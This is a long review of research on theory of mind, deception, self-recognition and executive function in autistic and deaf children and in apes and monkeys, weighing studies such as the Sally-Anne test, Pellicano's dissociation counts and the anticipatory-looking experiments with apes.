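In most children, false-belief understanding, lying and executive function improve over the same few years, so it is hard to tell which of them depend on the others. But many autistic children, and many deaf children who grow up without a sign language at home, begin to pass false-belief tests years later than other children. If lying, self-recognition or planning depends on understanding beliefs, it should also develop late in these children.

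### The Sally-Anne test

In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith told the hidden-object story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Each child saw it twice. Sally's marble ended up in Anne's box the first time and in the experimenter's pocket the second time. The table shows how many children answered correctly both times. Verbal mental age is the age at which an average child gets the same score on a vocabulary test.

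| Group | Average age | Average verbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 of 20 |
| Children with Down syndrome | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 of 14 |
| Typically developing children | 4 years 5 months | Not measured | 23 of 27 |

All 61 children remembered where the marble had been and knew where it was now, so the autistic children had followed the story. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location both times, as most 3-year-olds do, so they were not guessing. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group do not use a theory of mind. They also argued that intellectual disability could not explain the failures, since the children with Down syndrome had lower mental ages and did far better.

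That comparison is weaker than it looks. The formula from Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis predicts about 31% correct answers for typical children aged 2 years 11 months, but 86% of the children with Down syndrome passed. Vocabulary was evidently a poor guide to their performance, so an autistic child with a larger vocabulary may still have more trouble with the question.

Happé (1995) found that autistic children with better language pass theory of mind tests more often. They needed a verbal mental age of about 9 to have an even chance of passing, compared with about 4 for typically developing children. Many autistic children therefore do pass these tests, but later than typically developing children.

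### Hiding an object and hiding a fact

Sodian and Frith (1992) gave children two ways to stop a puppet thief from taking a sweet from a box. In one version, the child could lock the box. In the other, the child could only tell the thief, falsely, that it was locked. Locking the box is *sabotage*, which changes what the thief can do, whereas the lie works only by changing what he believes.

In *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review of 28 studies, Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021) report that the autistic children sabotaged the thief effectively but were generally worse than typically developing children at lying or pointing to the wrong place. Most autistic children with a verbal mental age of 4 or 5 failed to deceive him, while most typical 4-year-olds succeeded. Three of the five autistic children with verbal mental ages between 7 and 12 also succeeded. Once the researchers took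 false-belief scores into account, neither diagnosis nor verbal mental age predicted deception.

The sabotage version shows that the autistic children wanted to keep the sweet and understood that the thief was a rival. It does not rule out weak inhibitory control, because children can lock a box without overriding the habit of telling the truth. Hughes and Russell (1993) had autistic participants play the windows task without an opponent to deceive. The participants did no better than with an opponent, which is hard to explain by trouble understanding beliefs alone.

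In *Out of sight or out of mind?*, Baron-Cohen (1992) used a game that needs hardly any language. A child hides a penny in one hand and the experimenter guesses which. The autistic participants enjoyed the game and kept the penny out of sight but gave away where it was, which Baron-Cohen describes as hiding an object without hiding information. Common mistakes include leaving the empty hand open and moving the penny from one hand to the other in full view.

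Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020) report in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* that only 2 of 15 autistic participants in his experiment hid the information, compared with 10 of 15 participants with learning difficulties and 13 of 15 typically developing children. The autistic participants had an average mental age of about 6, and the typical children were not yet 4. Success correlated highly with false-belief scores. But Bagnall and colleagues describe another study in which autistic and typical children did equally well at the game.

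In *The ability to manipulate behavior and to understand manipulation of beliefs* (1996), Yirmiya, Solomonica-Levi and Shulman used the treasure game with footprints and then asked participants where the searcher would look. Bagnall and colleagues report that 6 of 14 autistic participants deceived the searcher, compared with 10 of 15 participants with intellectual disability and 15 of 16 typical children. The difference between the autistic participants and those with intellectual disability was not significant, but the groups were too small to show that they were equally good at deception.

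Only 2 of the 6 autistic participants who had deceived the searcher could then say where he would look, compared with 12 of 15 typical children. The other four had apparently used tactical deception without being able to predict what a deceived person would do. But four people are weak evidence, and in a similar later experiment, 7 of the 10 autistic participants who deceived someone also predicted the result.

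Autistic children do much better when a lie needs only a word or two. In *Exploring the Ability to Deceive in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2011), they lied both to hide that they had peeked at a toy and to be polite about a disappointing present. In the peeking task, 14 of 15 autistic children denied peeking, but only one of these 14 then pretended not to know what the toy was, according to Bagnall and colleagues' review.

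The researchers found no link between lying and false-belief understanding in the autistic children. A link would have been hard to detect because nearly all of these children lied and nearly all of the liars gave themselves away. The typically developing children varied more. The conference poster *Lie-Telling, Theory of Mind, and Verbal Ability in Children with ASD* (Li, Kelley and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of .70 in this group between understanding beliefs about beliefs and hiding knowledge of the toy, after controlling for verbal mental age.

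In *Lie-telling behavior in children with autism and its relation to false-belief understanding*, Talwar and colleagues (2012) found a larger difference in lying itself. Among children who peeked, 72% of the autistic children lied about it, compared with 96% of the others. Liars also had higher false-belief scores than children who confessed. According to Bagnall and colleagues, however, liars and confessors had similar scores within each group. These peeking experiments are all small, but most indicate that autistic children can deny peeking long before they can keep their later answers consistent with the lie. This fits the view that only the later stages of lying depend on working out what the listener thinks.

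Trouble understanding beliefs may not be the only reason autistic children find it hard to lie. In a hiding game, how often they lied correlated at .62 with working memory and .46 with false-belief understanding. *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder's Lying is Correlated with Their Working Memory* (Ma, Sai and colleagues, 2019) argues from this study that working memory matters and theory of mind does not, but the study was too small to show that the two correlations differ.

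By adulthood, the difference in deception between autistic and non-autistic people may be small, at least for some. Van Tiel and colleagues had 27 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults play a computer game in which the player and an opponent both try to reach a treasure that only the player can see. A player could lure the opponent into a trap by first moving away from the treasure. The autistic adults, who had an average IQ of 119, deceived the opponent less often at first but learned faster, and overall they deceived it as often as the non-autistic adults did. The opponent was a program that moved in the player's direction, so a player could win by noticing that pattern, without thinking about beliefs.

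### Self-recognition

Most evidence suggests that autistic children recognise themselves in a mirror at about the usual mental age. *Delayed self-recognition in children with autism spectrum disorder* (Lind and Bowler, 2009) cites four studies in which they did so at a mental age of about 18 months. In *Self representation in children with and without Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2012), however, only 55% of 20 autistic children recognised themselves in a mirror, compared with all 66 typically developing children, even though the autistic children all had a mental age of at least 2.

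Lind and Bowler used the delayed video with a sticker to test whether autistic children also understand that they are the same person over time. They tested 30 autistic children and 30 other children, of whom 16 were typically developing and 14 had learning disabilities. Both groups had an average verbal mental age of about 6. All the children also took a version of the crayon-box test that used a sweet tube.

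Three autistic children could not find the sticker even with live video. Of the remaining 27, 25 found it from the delayed recording, as did all 30 comparison children. On the false-belief question, 14 of 28 autistic children answered correctly (50%), compared with 24 of 30 comparison children (80%). At most five of the 14 autistic children who failed this question had also failed to find the sticker, so at least nine passed the delayed video test but failed the false-belief question.

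This is a clear dissociation, but it runs in one direction and is not unique to autism, since six comparison children also found the sticker and failed the false-belief question. The video test was easy for nearly everyone, as expected, because typical children pass it at about 4 and these children had an average mental age of 6. It could not have revealed a delay that the autistic children had already made up, or a slight one that remained. Some delay may remain, as 22% of the autistic children reached for the sticker without a prompt, compared with 43% of the others, though a difference of this size could be chance.

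Lind and Bowler also doubt that the test measures a sense of oneself over time. A child might see that the figure on the screen looks like her and reach for the sticker, without realising that the recording shows her as she was three minutes ago. They suggest comparing a recording from three minutes ago with one from a week ago. A child who only matches appearances should reach for the sticker in both cases, while one who understands the passage of time should realise that a week-old sticker is probably gone.

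### Which comes first, self-control or theory of mind

Autistic children often have difficulty with tests of both executive function and false belief. Psychologists have offered opposite explanations. Josef Perner argues that executive function depends on theory of mind. One test of executive function is the hand game, in which a child must point a finger when the experimenter makes a fist, and make a fist when the experimenter points. Perner thinks a child can resist copying only if she understands that the urge to copy is in her mind and will make her act unless she overrides it.

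James Russell argues that theory of mind depends on executive function. In his account, a child experiences her actions as coming from her intentions by controlling and monitoring them, and she cannot come to understand mental states without that experience. He later emphasized holding rules in mind and switching between them more, because his own experiments cast doubt on whether autistic people have particular trouble monitoring their actions.

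If Perner is right, no child should have good executive function but poor theory of mind, and if Russell is right, no child should have the opposite pattern. Each account rules out only one of these patterns because neither psychologist thinks that one ability is enough to produce the other.

In *Links Between Theory of Mind and Executive Function in Young Children*, Pellicano (2007) looked for both combinations in 30 autistic children aged 4 to 7. She compared them with 40 typically developing children of similar age, vocabulary and nonverbal ability, and called a score low if it was more than one standard deviation below the comparison group's average. The table shows how many autistic children had each combination.

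| Executive function test | Neither score low | Only theory of mind low | Only executive function low | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand game | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tower of London | 10 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Card sorting with changing rules | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| All tests combined, including mazes | 10 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

On the combined score, eight children had low theory of mind but not low executive function, which Perner's account rules out. No children had low executive function but not low theory of mind, which Russell's account rules out. If the two abilities were unrelated, about four children should have shown this second pattern, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 700.

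The abilities are therefore linked in these children, and the pattern favours Russell's account. The same pattern could still arise from one underlying ability if the false-belief tests were harder for autistic children. Pellicano thinks this unlikely, because scores on the two kinds of test varied by similar amounts in the comparison group. Language is a more serious rival explanation, because good language could help with both kinds of test, and the ten children with no low score had an average verbal IQ of 111, compared with about 95 for the rest. But after Pellicano accounted for verbal IQ, executive function still explained another 14% of the variation in theory-of-mind scores.

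Ozonoff, Pennington and Rogers (1991) found nearly the opposite in an older group, with an average age of about 12. By their measure, 96% of the autistic participants had impaired executive function, but only 52% had difficulty with ordinary false-belief tests. At least 44% therefore had impaired executive function without difficulty on those tests, a combination that Russell's account rules out. However, Ozonoff and colleagues counted any score below the comparison group's average as an impairment, so about half of the comparison group would also count as impaired.

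Age may also explain part of the disagreement. Typical children pass these false-belief tests at about 4, so a 12-year-old who passes may have acquired the understanding years late. In Ozonoff's group, 87% had difficulty with questions about beliefs about beliefs. Pellicano tested children closer to the age at which the abilities first develop. Her results also agree with the longitudinal finding that early executive function predicts later false-belief understanding, so Russell's account seems better supported.

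Seven autistic children had low false-belief scores but planned about as well as the comparison group on the Tower of London test, so planning a few moves ahead does not seem to require much understanding of beliefs. However, 13 of the 30 autistic children had low scores on the Tower of London. The autistic and comparison groups did about equally well on mazes, a simpler planning test.

In the typically developing group, the Tower of London, a planning test, was the only executive test that still correlated with theory of mind (.35) after controls for age and ability. Carlson, Moses and Claxton had found no link between planning and theory of mind in preschoolers, so the evidence conflicts. Foresight may also be weaker in autistic children. *Episodic Foresight in Typically-Developing Children and Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hanson, 2013) found that they did worse on several foresight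 tests than typical children of the same mental age. This difference would be surprising if theory of mind were the only ability to lag in autism.

### Language, motivation and variety

In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) object to the whole line of research. They argue that false-belief tests depend heavily on language, that several well-known findings have not replicated, and that different theory-of-mind tests often do not correlate with each other or with social behavior. They also consider the claim harmful to autistic people.

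The best reply to the objection about language comes from a similar test that does not involve beliefs. A child photographs an object, someone moves the object, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. Pellicano cites two studies in which autistic children passed this test, so they do not seem to fail belief tests because the story is complicated or because the object's present location misleads them. She also cites later work that questions whether the photograph test is as demanding as the belief test.

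Tests that use little or no language give similar results. The Transmitter's *Game tests theory of mind in autism, intellectual disability* describes a penny-hiding experiment with children who had language impairments. About 91% understood the guessing part of the game, but when hiding the penny, the autistic children made more mistakes and tried fewer tricks than the others. Senju et al. (2010) found that autistic children also failed an anticipatory-looking test that typical children passed. This is weaker evidence because similar tests have often failed to replicate with toddlers.

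Motivation and social experience probably explain part of the difference in deception. In one experiment that Bagnall and colleagues review, autistic children learned to deceive an opponent on a computer faster when they thought it was a machine than when they thought it was a person. In another, autistic children were slower than typical children to learn from social cues to distrust an opponent, but learned at a similar rate from non-social cues. These children were able to learn the winning move, but they seem to have learned less from watching people.

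Gernsbacher and Yergeau are also right that "autistic people lack a theory of mind" is false as a general statement. A fifth of the autistic children passed the Sally-Anne test in 1985, half passed Lind and Bowler's question, and a third of Pellicano's group had no low scores. Those who pass can still show subtle differences. Begeer, Bernstein and colleagues (2012), in *A continuous false belief task reveals egocentric biases in children and adolescents*, let participants choose any point in a space instead of one of two containers. The autistic participants' answers were biased towards what they themselves knew.

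Despite this variety, the findings can help show whether the abilities develop separately. A few reliably tested children are enough to show that someone can have one ability and lack the other, whereas an average for autistic children is little evidence either way. Pellicano's counts and Lind and Bowler's results are therefore informative, whatever causes autism.

### Deaf children and conversation

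Deaf children provide a stronger test of the role of language, because most have neither autism nor an intellectual disability. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, many of whom know little sign language when the child is born. These children may reach school having had few conversations about what people think, while deaf children whose parents sign fluently have such conversations from the start.

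Peterson and Siegal (1995) gave the Sally-Anne test to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13 with normal intelligence, and 17 failed. Later studies showed that deaf children of signing parents pass at about the same age as hearing children, so deafness itself was not the cause. In a study of 176 deaf children aged about 4 to 8, Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007) found that those with hearing parents were late on the ordinary story tests and did no better on picture tests that required little language. Trouble understanding the question therefore does not explain the delay.

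Weak executive function does not seem to explain why deaf children who learn to sign late have difficulty with theory of mind. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002) found that late signers did worse than native signers at working out what a character in a picture was thinking, even after the study controlled for executive function, grammar and nonverbal ability. Executive function may be necessary for understanding beliefs, as Russell holds, but the late signers appear to have lacked something else.

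A new sign language in Nicaragua let researchers study how language affects theory of mind in adults. Deaf children began to create it after special schools opened in the late 1970s. The first pupils used an early form with few signs for mental states, and the younger pupils who learned it from them developed it further. Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave both generations a false-belief test using pictures. The older signers, by then in their twenties, mostly failed, while the younger ones did much better.

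Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and their false-belief scores had risen. They already had more than 20 years of social experience, so that alone had not been enough. The study was small, and nobody assigned the signers to learn new words, so some other change could have contributed. But together with the findings on late-signing children, it is good evidence that language about mental states helps people understand false beliefs. An ability that depends on this kind of conversation can develop years later than abilities that do not.

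### Beijing, Kenya and Cameroon

Children's surroundings can also change which ability comes first. Sabbagh, Xu and colleagues (2006) compared 109 preschoolers in Beijing with 107 in the United States. The Chinese children did better on every test of executive function but were no better at understanding false beliefs. Within each country, though, children with better executive function had better theory of mind.

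We would expect this if executive function is necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind. It is less clear what the Beijing children lacked. Perhaps it was siblings, since many may have had none, and several studies have found that children with siblings tend to pass false-belief tests earlier.

Children in different cultures can also learn the steps of theory of mind in different orders. Wellman, Fang and colleagues (2006) found that American and Australian children usually understand that two people can hold different opinions before they understand that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is inside. Children in Beijing usually learn these in the opposite order, and Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) found that Iranian children do too. Wellman and colleagues suggest that the order differs because Chinese parents talk more about knowledge and learning, while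 Western parents talk more about personal opinions.

If children can take the two steps in either order, neither step can be a precondition for the other or simply be harder. Children in all of these countries came to understand false beliefs after both steps, so the reversal does not show that all parts of theory of mind can develop in any order.

Pass rates on the mirror self-recognition test vary even more between societies. Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified mark test to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to 6 years, and only two touched or removed the mark. Pass rates were also low in rural Fiji, Peru, Saint Lucia and Grenada, but most children in the United States and Canada passed. It is very unlikely that nearly all Kenyan 5-year-olds fail to recognise themselves. Many of the children stood still and stared at their reflection, and Broesch and colleagues suggest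 they may have been unsure whether they were allowed to remove a mark an adult had put there.

Keller, Yovsi and colleagues (2004) compared self-recognition with self-control in toddlers aged 18 to 20 months. Those from Greek middle-class families did better on the mark test, while those from Nso farming families in Cameroon were better at doing what their mothers asked and leaving forbidden things alone. A toddler who has learned to leave things alone may leave the mark alone too, so the Nso children's self-control could itself be the reason they failed the mark test. The apparent double dissociation between the two groups may therefore not show that self-recognition and self-control develop separately.

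## Experiments on belief and deception in apes and monkeys

Conversations about what people think seem to help deaf children understand false beliefs. Apes and monkeys have no such conversations, so experiments with them can show how far theory of mind and deception develop without language. Chimpanzees hide from competitors when taking food and seem to know what others can see. It is much less certain whether any ape or monkey understands false beliefs.

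### Sarah and the masked trainer

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They showed Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a person failing to reach bananas. A trainer paused each tape, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he could not cue her. One photograph showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the person had to take heavy blocks out of a box before moving it.

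Sarah may have understood that the person wanted the bananas, or she may have chosen the photograph that completed a familiar sequence, since she had often climbed and reached for things herself. Premack and Woodruff also tried less familiar problems, such as a person locked in a cage, and she again consistently chose the right photographs. But she may have picked the photograph of a key only because she associated keys with locks.

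Woodruff and Premack (1979) then tested deception. They trained four chimpanzees to show people where to find hidden food. One trainer shared the food, while a second, masked trainer kept it all. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) report in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* that only two of the chimpanzees learned to stop helping the masked trainer, and that they needed dozens of trials. Two eventually pointed him to the empty container, but still did so less than 80% of the time after about 190 trials with each trainer.

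The number of trials matters because a chimpanzee that understood how to mislead the trainer should have started soon after learning that he kept the food. Over dozens of trials, it could instead have learned a rule about the mask. Slow learning does not prove that the chimpanzees lacked understanding, though, because the researchers had trained them to point at food. Even 3-year-olds find it hard to stop pointing at food when pointing means losing a chocolate.

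### What others can see and know

Later experiments relied on competition for food, which chimpanzees experience every day. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) let a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The subordinate preferred the piece that a barrier hid from the dominant, even when it had to choose before the dominant moved. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) then put all the food behind barriers. Subordinates were more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not watched someone put it there.

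Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments to check the first result. They confirmed that subordinates got more of the hidden food than of the visible food, but proposed that chimpanzees may simply feel safer eating near a barrier. This preference would not explain the second result, because the food was behind a barrier whether or not the dominant had seen it go there.

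In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested whether bonobos help a partner who lacks information. A bonobo saw where a treat was hidden, while Townrow either watched too or had his view blocked by a barrier. He then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*). When he had not seen the hiding place, the bonobos pointed in about 20% more trials and 1.5 seconds sooner (Slashdot, *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't*). Only three bonobos took part, and Catherine Crockford, an outside researcher quoted by Michigan Public (2025), noted that at least two of them showed the difference.

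In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) attributes the result to rewards. In the practice trials, the partner watched the food being hidden and then handed it over even if the bonobo did not point. When a barrier blocked his view in the test, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. The bonobos could therefore have learned that pointing was worthwhile only when there had been a barrier. In an earlier experiment by Tauzin and others, apes had no chance to practise and did not give ignorant partners more useful information, though human infants did.

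This is a serious objection to the bonobo result. If the bonobos pointed more for the ignorant partner from the first trials, rewards during the test could not explain it, though earlier experience with people still might. The objection is weaker against the chimpanzee experiments, where the animals competed with each other and nobody had rewarded them for pointing.

### Hiding from a human competitor

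Hare and colleagues (2006) tested whether chimpanzees also control what a competitor sees. A person sat in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on either side. Eight chimpanzees first learned that he would pull the food away if they approached. The researchers then varied which approaches he could see. In one condition, he turned his face towards one piece and his chest towards the other. The table shows how often the chimpanzees approached on the side where he was less likely to notice them.

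| Choice | Average share of approaches | Chimpanzees that did so on their first approach |
|---|---|---|
| Behind his back or in front of him | 81% | 6 of 8 |
| On the side of his chest or of his face | 67% | 6 of 8 |
| Behind his back or in front of him (repeated) | 79% | 5 of 8 |
| Behind an opaque or a transparent barrier | 71% | 7 of 8 |
| Behind two opaque barriers or none | 80% | 6 of 8 |
| Behind a solid or a divided barrier | 77% | 7 of 8 |

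The chimpanzees did not learn to hide during the test, since most hid on their first approach and they did not hide more as the trials went on. In three of the six conditions, hiding never got them the food, because the person took it away whatever they did. They also had no general liking for large barriers, since they did not prefer the larger of two barriers when neither blocked the person's view.

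The divided barrier tested another explanation, that a chimpanzee may have learned to take food where it cannot see its rival's face, without realising that the rival cannot see it either. Behind this barrier, a chimpanzee could avoid seeing the person's face while he could still see part of its body. The chimpanzees nevertheless preferred the solid barrier.

Some chimpanzees moved one to three metres away from the food, then returned by a route the person could not see. They did this in about 15% of trials in the first two tests, but never when the person was absent and never in the third test, where the barriers already hid their first steps. Hare and colleagues suggest that they may have been hiding their attempt to hide. Robert, the only adult male, often begged for the food or put on a display in full view instead.

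These are much better examples of tactical deception than the trials with the masked trainer, because the chimpanzees worked out what to do in new situations. But to take food unnoticed, they needed to understand only what the person could see, not whether the person held a false belief.

### Choices that depend on a false belief

Apes have usually failed tests in which finding food depended on working out what someone falsely believed. In a test by Call and Tomasello (1999), a helper watched someone hide a reward in one of two boxes and then left the room. The hider swapped the boxes while the helper was away, so she marked the wrong one when she returned. To find the reward, participants had to realise that the helper was mistaken and choose the other box. Five-year-old children did this, but 4-year-olds and apes did not. All three groups chose correctly when the helper had seen the swap.

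Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) found that chimpanzees competing for food took account of whether a rival knew where the food was, but not of whether the rival was mistaken about it. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perception and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

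*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) reports more success with a test in which apes did not have to compete. A person put an object in one of two boxes and left, and an assistant moved it to the other box and locked both. When the person came back, he tugged at the box where he had left the object. The ape could then unlock either box for him and received a grape whichever it chose.

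If the person does not know that the object was moved, he probably wants it, so an ape should unlock the box that now holds it. The 17 apes tested when he did not know unlocked that box in 77% of trials, compared with 53% for 17 apes that had seen him watch the move. In a second experiment, apes unlocked it in 72% of trials when he had a false belief about where the object was, but in 50% when he had never seen where it went. The apes therefore did not simply assume that a person who did not know where the object was must be looking for it.

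The results only partly match what we would expect if apes understood beliefs. When the person had watched the object being moved, he knew the box he was pulling at was empty, so apes should have unlocked that box for him, but they chose at random. In the false-belief condition, the assistant moved the object furtively, which may have drawn the apes' attention to its new location. An ape could also succeed by knowing only that people go back to where they left things.

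### Where apes look before a mistaken person acts

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted the anticipatory-looking test that Southgate and colleagues had used with toddlers. To hold the apes' attention, they filmed fights between a person and an actor dressed as King Kong. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks. In another, he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. While the person was away, King Kong left, taking the stone with him if he had stolen one. When the person came back and moved towards the middle, an eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked.

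As in the toddler experiment, there were two versions, so that always looking at the last hiding place would not work. For half of the apes, King Kong or the stone moved to the second hiding place while the person was still there watching. For the other half, it moved after he had left. The apes had never seen what the person did when he was mistaken. The table includes a later control experiment that replaced the people with moving shapes.

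| Film | Apes tested | Looked first where the person or shape had last been present with the object | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Boxes, with shapes | 43 | 14 | 8 | 21 |

Chance alone would produce a result as uneven as the haystack result about one time in ten, and one as uneven as the box result about one time in 60. The evidence was stronger when the researchers combined the results from both films for the 29 apes that had seen both (*p* = .001). Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans did not differ significantly.

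In *Apes Submentalise*, Heyes (2017) proposed that apes could do this without considering what the person thought or even what he would do. The person wore a bright green shirt, and seeing the green again might have reminded the apes where the stone had been when they last saw that colour. She calls such simple effects of memory and attention *submentalising* and suggested repeating the test with coloured shapes.

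*A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) replaced the actors in the original experiment with a green semicircle and a grey triangle. About half of the apes looked at one of the two boxes, compared with almost three-quarters in the original experiment, and those that looked did not significantly favour the box Heyes's explanation predicts. The researchers concluded that submentalising could not explain their earlier result.

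The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A significant result with people and a non-significant one with shapes do not show that the two results differ. With people, 77% of first looks went to the predicted box, compared with 64% with shapes, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. In the version where the object moved only after the person or shape had left, the results were almost identical, at 9 of 12 with the person and 8 of 11 with the shape. The apes did not look at the predicted box for longer in the control film, which counts against Heyes's explanation but does not rule it out.

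### Reading behaviour or reading minds

Another objection to nearly all these experiments is that an ape may predict what someone will do from observable cues, such as where that person was looking, without representing anything in the person's mind. *Chimpanzee minds*, by Povinelli and Vonk (2003), proposes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had this ability to form general rules about behaviour, and that humans later evolved a second system that interprets the same behaviour in terms of mental states.

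Passing a single test cannot show whether apes reason about mental states, because any prediction based on a mental state could also come from a direct rule. For example, an ape could predict that someone who did not see a stone leave the left box will reach left, without considering his belief that the stone is still there. Krupenye and colleagues concede that apes could pass their test by expecting people to search for an object where they last saw it.

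Direct rules explain success across many situations less easily than success in one. Suppose a rival can fail to see food for any of four reasons, and that not seeing it affects three of the rival's actions. A chimpanzee that links each reason directly to each action needs 4 × 3 = 12 rules. If it understands that the rival can't see the food in all four cases, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7, four linking the reasons to not seeing and three linking not seeing to the actions. Mind-reading therefore takes fewer rules, but nobody knows how many rules a chimpanzee can learn.

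In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) proposed a more direct test. An animal tries on goggles that it either can or cannot see through, and then meets someone wearing an identical-looking pair. Since the wearer looks and acts the same in both cases, the animal must use its own experience of the goggles to tell whether the wearer can see.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, applied this idea in their looking test. They showed 47 apes a cloth-covered barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 of them, but the other 24 could see through it up close. From a distance, the two kinds looked the same. All the apes then watched a film in which a person saw King Kong hide an object and then went behind such a barrier. King Kong moved the object to a second box and then took the object away.

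Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the person to reach for the first box, while those that knew it as see-through should expect him to know that the object had gone. The researchers measured how long each ape looked at the two boxes:

score = (time on first box − time on second box) / (time on first box + time on second box)

The score is 1 if the ape looked only at the first box, −1 if it looked only at the second and 0 if it looked at both for equal time. Thirty apes looked at one or both boxes. The 13 that knew the barrier as opaque favoured the first box, while the 17 that knew it as see-through had no clear preference, and the groups differed significantly (*p* = .033).

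This answers Heyes's point about the green shirt better than the film with shapes does, because both groups saw the same colours and movements. It also rules out the simplest behaviour rule. However, the groups did not differ in where they looked first, which was the main measure in 2016. Using two measures gives two opportunities for a chance result, and a standard correction would raise the *p*-value to about .066.

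Even a reliable difference would not establish that apes understand beliefs. They might have learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applied a rule about where people search. Kano and colleagues reply that an ape would still be applying its own experience of seeing to someone else.

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly suggest an explanation between the two, in which infants have a simple system for tracking where someone last encountered an object. An ape with such a system would pass all these tests, but it would fail a test in which someone was wrong about *what* an object was. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a person who has seen each side separately thinks there are two toys. To predict what he will do, an ape would have to consider how he thinks of the toy as well as where he last saw it. Kano and colleagues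 recommend testing whether apes can track false beliefs of this kind.

### Replications and monkeys

The failed replications with toddlers are a reason for caution about the ape results too. Kano and colleagues note that replications with humans were least successful with the version in which the object moves after the person leaves. Apes succeeded in this version in both 2016 and 2019. The dramatic films may have held the apes' attention better than the original clips held the toddlers' attention, or the ape samples may have been too small to reveal the same problem.

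The 2019 experiment is only a partial replication, because several of the same researchers ran it and most of the apes had taken part before. The preference for the first box remained when the team excluded the three apes in the opaque group that had already seen this version, but that left only 11. An experiment by another team, with apes new to the films, would be more convincing.

Hayashi and colleagues (2020) found that macaque monkeys also looked in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search. When the researchers silenced part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, this tendency disappeared.

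Other experiments suggest that monkeys understand what people see and know, but not what they falsely believe. Flombaum and Santos (2005) found that free-ranging rhesus macaques preferred to steal a grape from a person who could not see it. Marticorena and colleagues (2011) then gave rhesus macaques a test like the one Onishi and Baillargeon used with infants. The monkeys looked longer when a person knew where an object was but reached for the wrong place. When the person had a false belief about the object's location, the monkeys did not look longer at either reach.

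A monkey that expected people to search where they last saw something would have passed this test, so these monkeys seem not to have used even that behaviour rule. They may have stopped predicting what the person would do once her information was out of date.

Kano, Call and Krupenye (2020), in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*, suggest that the monkeys failed because simple live scenes did not hold their attention. Inattention may partly explain the failure, but the same monkeys paid enough attention to succeed when the person knew where the object was. The paper replies to Horschler, MacLean and Santos, who argue that positive results with apes and monkeys need cautious interpretation for much the same reasons as those with infants.

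### Deception without false beliefs

Chimpanzees can deceive without understanding false beliefs, at least when deceiving means keeping out of sight. They hid from a human competitor on their first attempts, but apes repeatedly failed when choosing food required working out what someone falsely believed. The looking and helping experiments leave open the possibility that apes have some understanding of false beliefs but cannot use it when they are concentrating on getting food.

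The evidence is much weaker for deception that gives someone false information. The two chimpanzees that sent the masked trainer to the wrong container needed so much practice that they may only have learned which response to make. Children show a similar difference at age 3, when they hide what they are doing from an adult but mostly still point a competitor to the right box.

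## Experiments on self-recognition and planning in apes and monkeys

Great apes and rhesus monkeys both take account of what others can see, but only the apes recognise themselves in a mirror without training. Apes also save tools they will need hours later, though psychologists disagree about whether the apes imagine the future when they do so. In earlier versions of the forked-tube test, apes usually covered only one exit, but in a version published in 2026, some chimpanzees regularly covered both.

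### Gallup's mirror experiment

*Simian Selves* describes how Gordon Gallup put a mirror outside the cages of four wild-born chimpanzees in 1970. At first they behaved as if they had met another chimpanzee. After a few days, they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see.

After the chimpanzees had spent ten days with a mirror, Gallup anaesthetised them and put red dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and did not irritate the skin. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees rarely touched the marks after they woke up until Gallup brought back the mirror. Then they touched them repeatedly, and some smelled their fingers. Gallup tested three species of macaque in the same way. Even after three weeks with the mirror, the monkeys treated the reflection as another monkey and ignored the marks.

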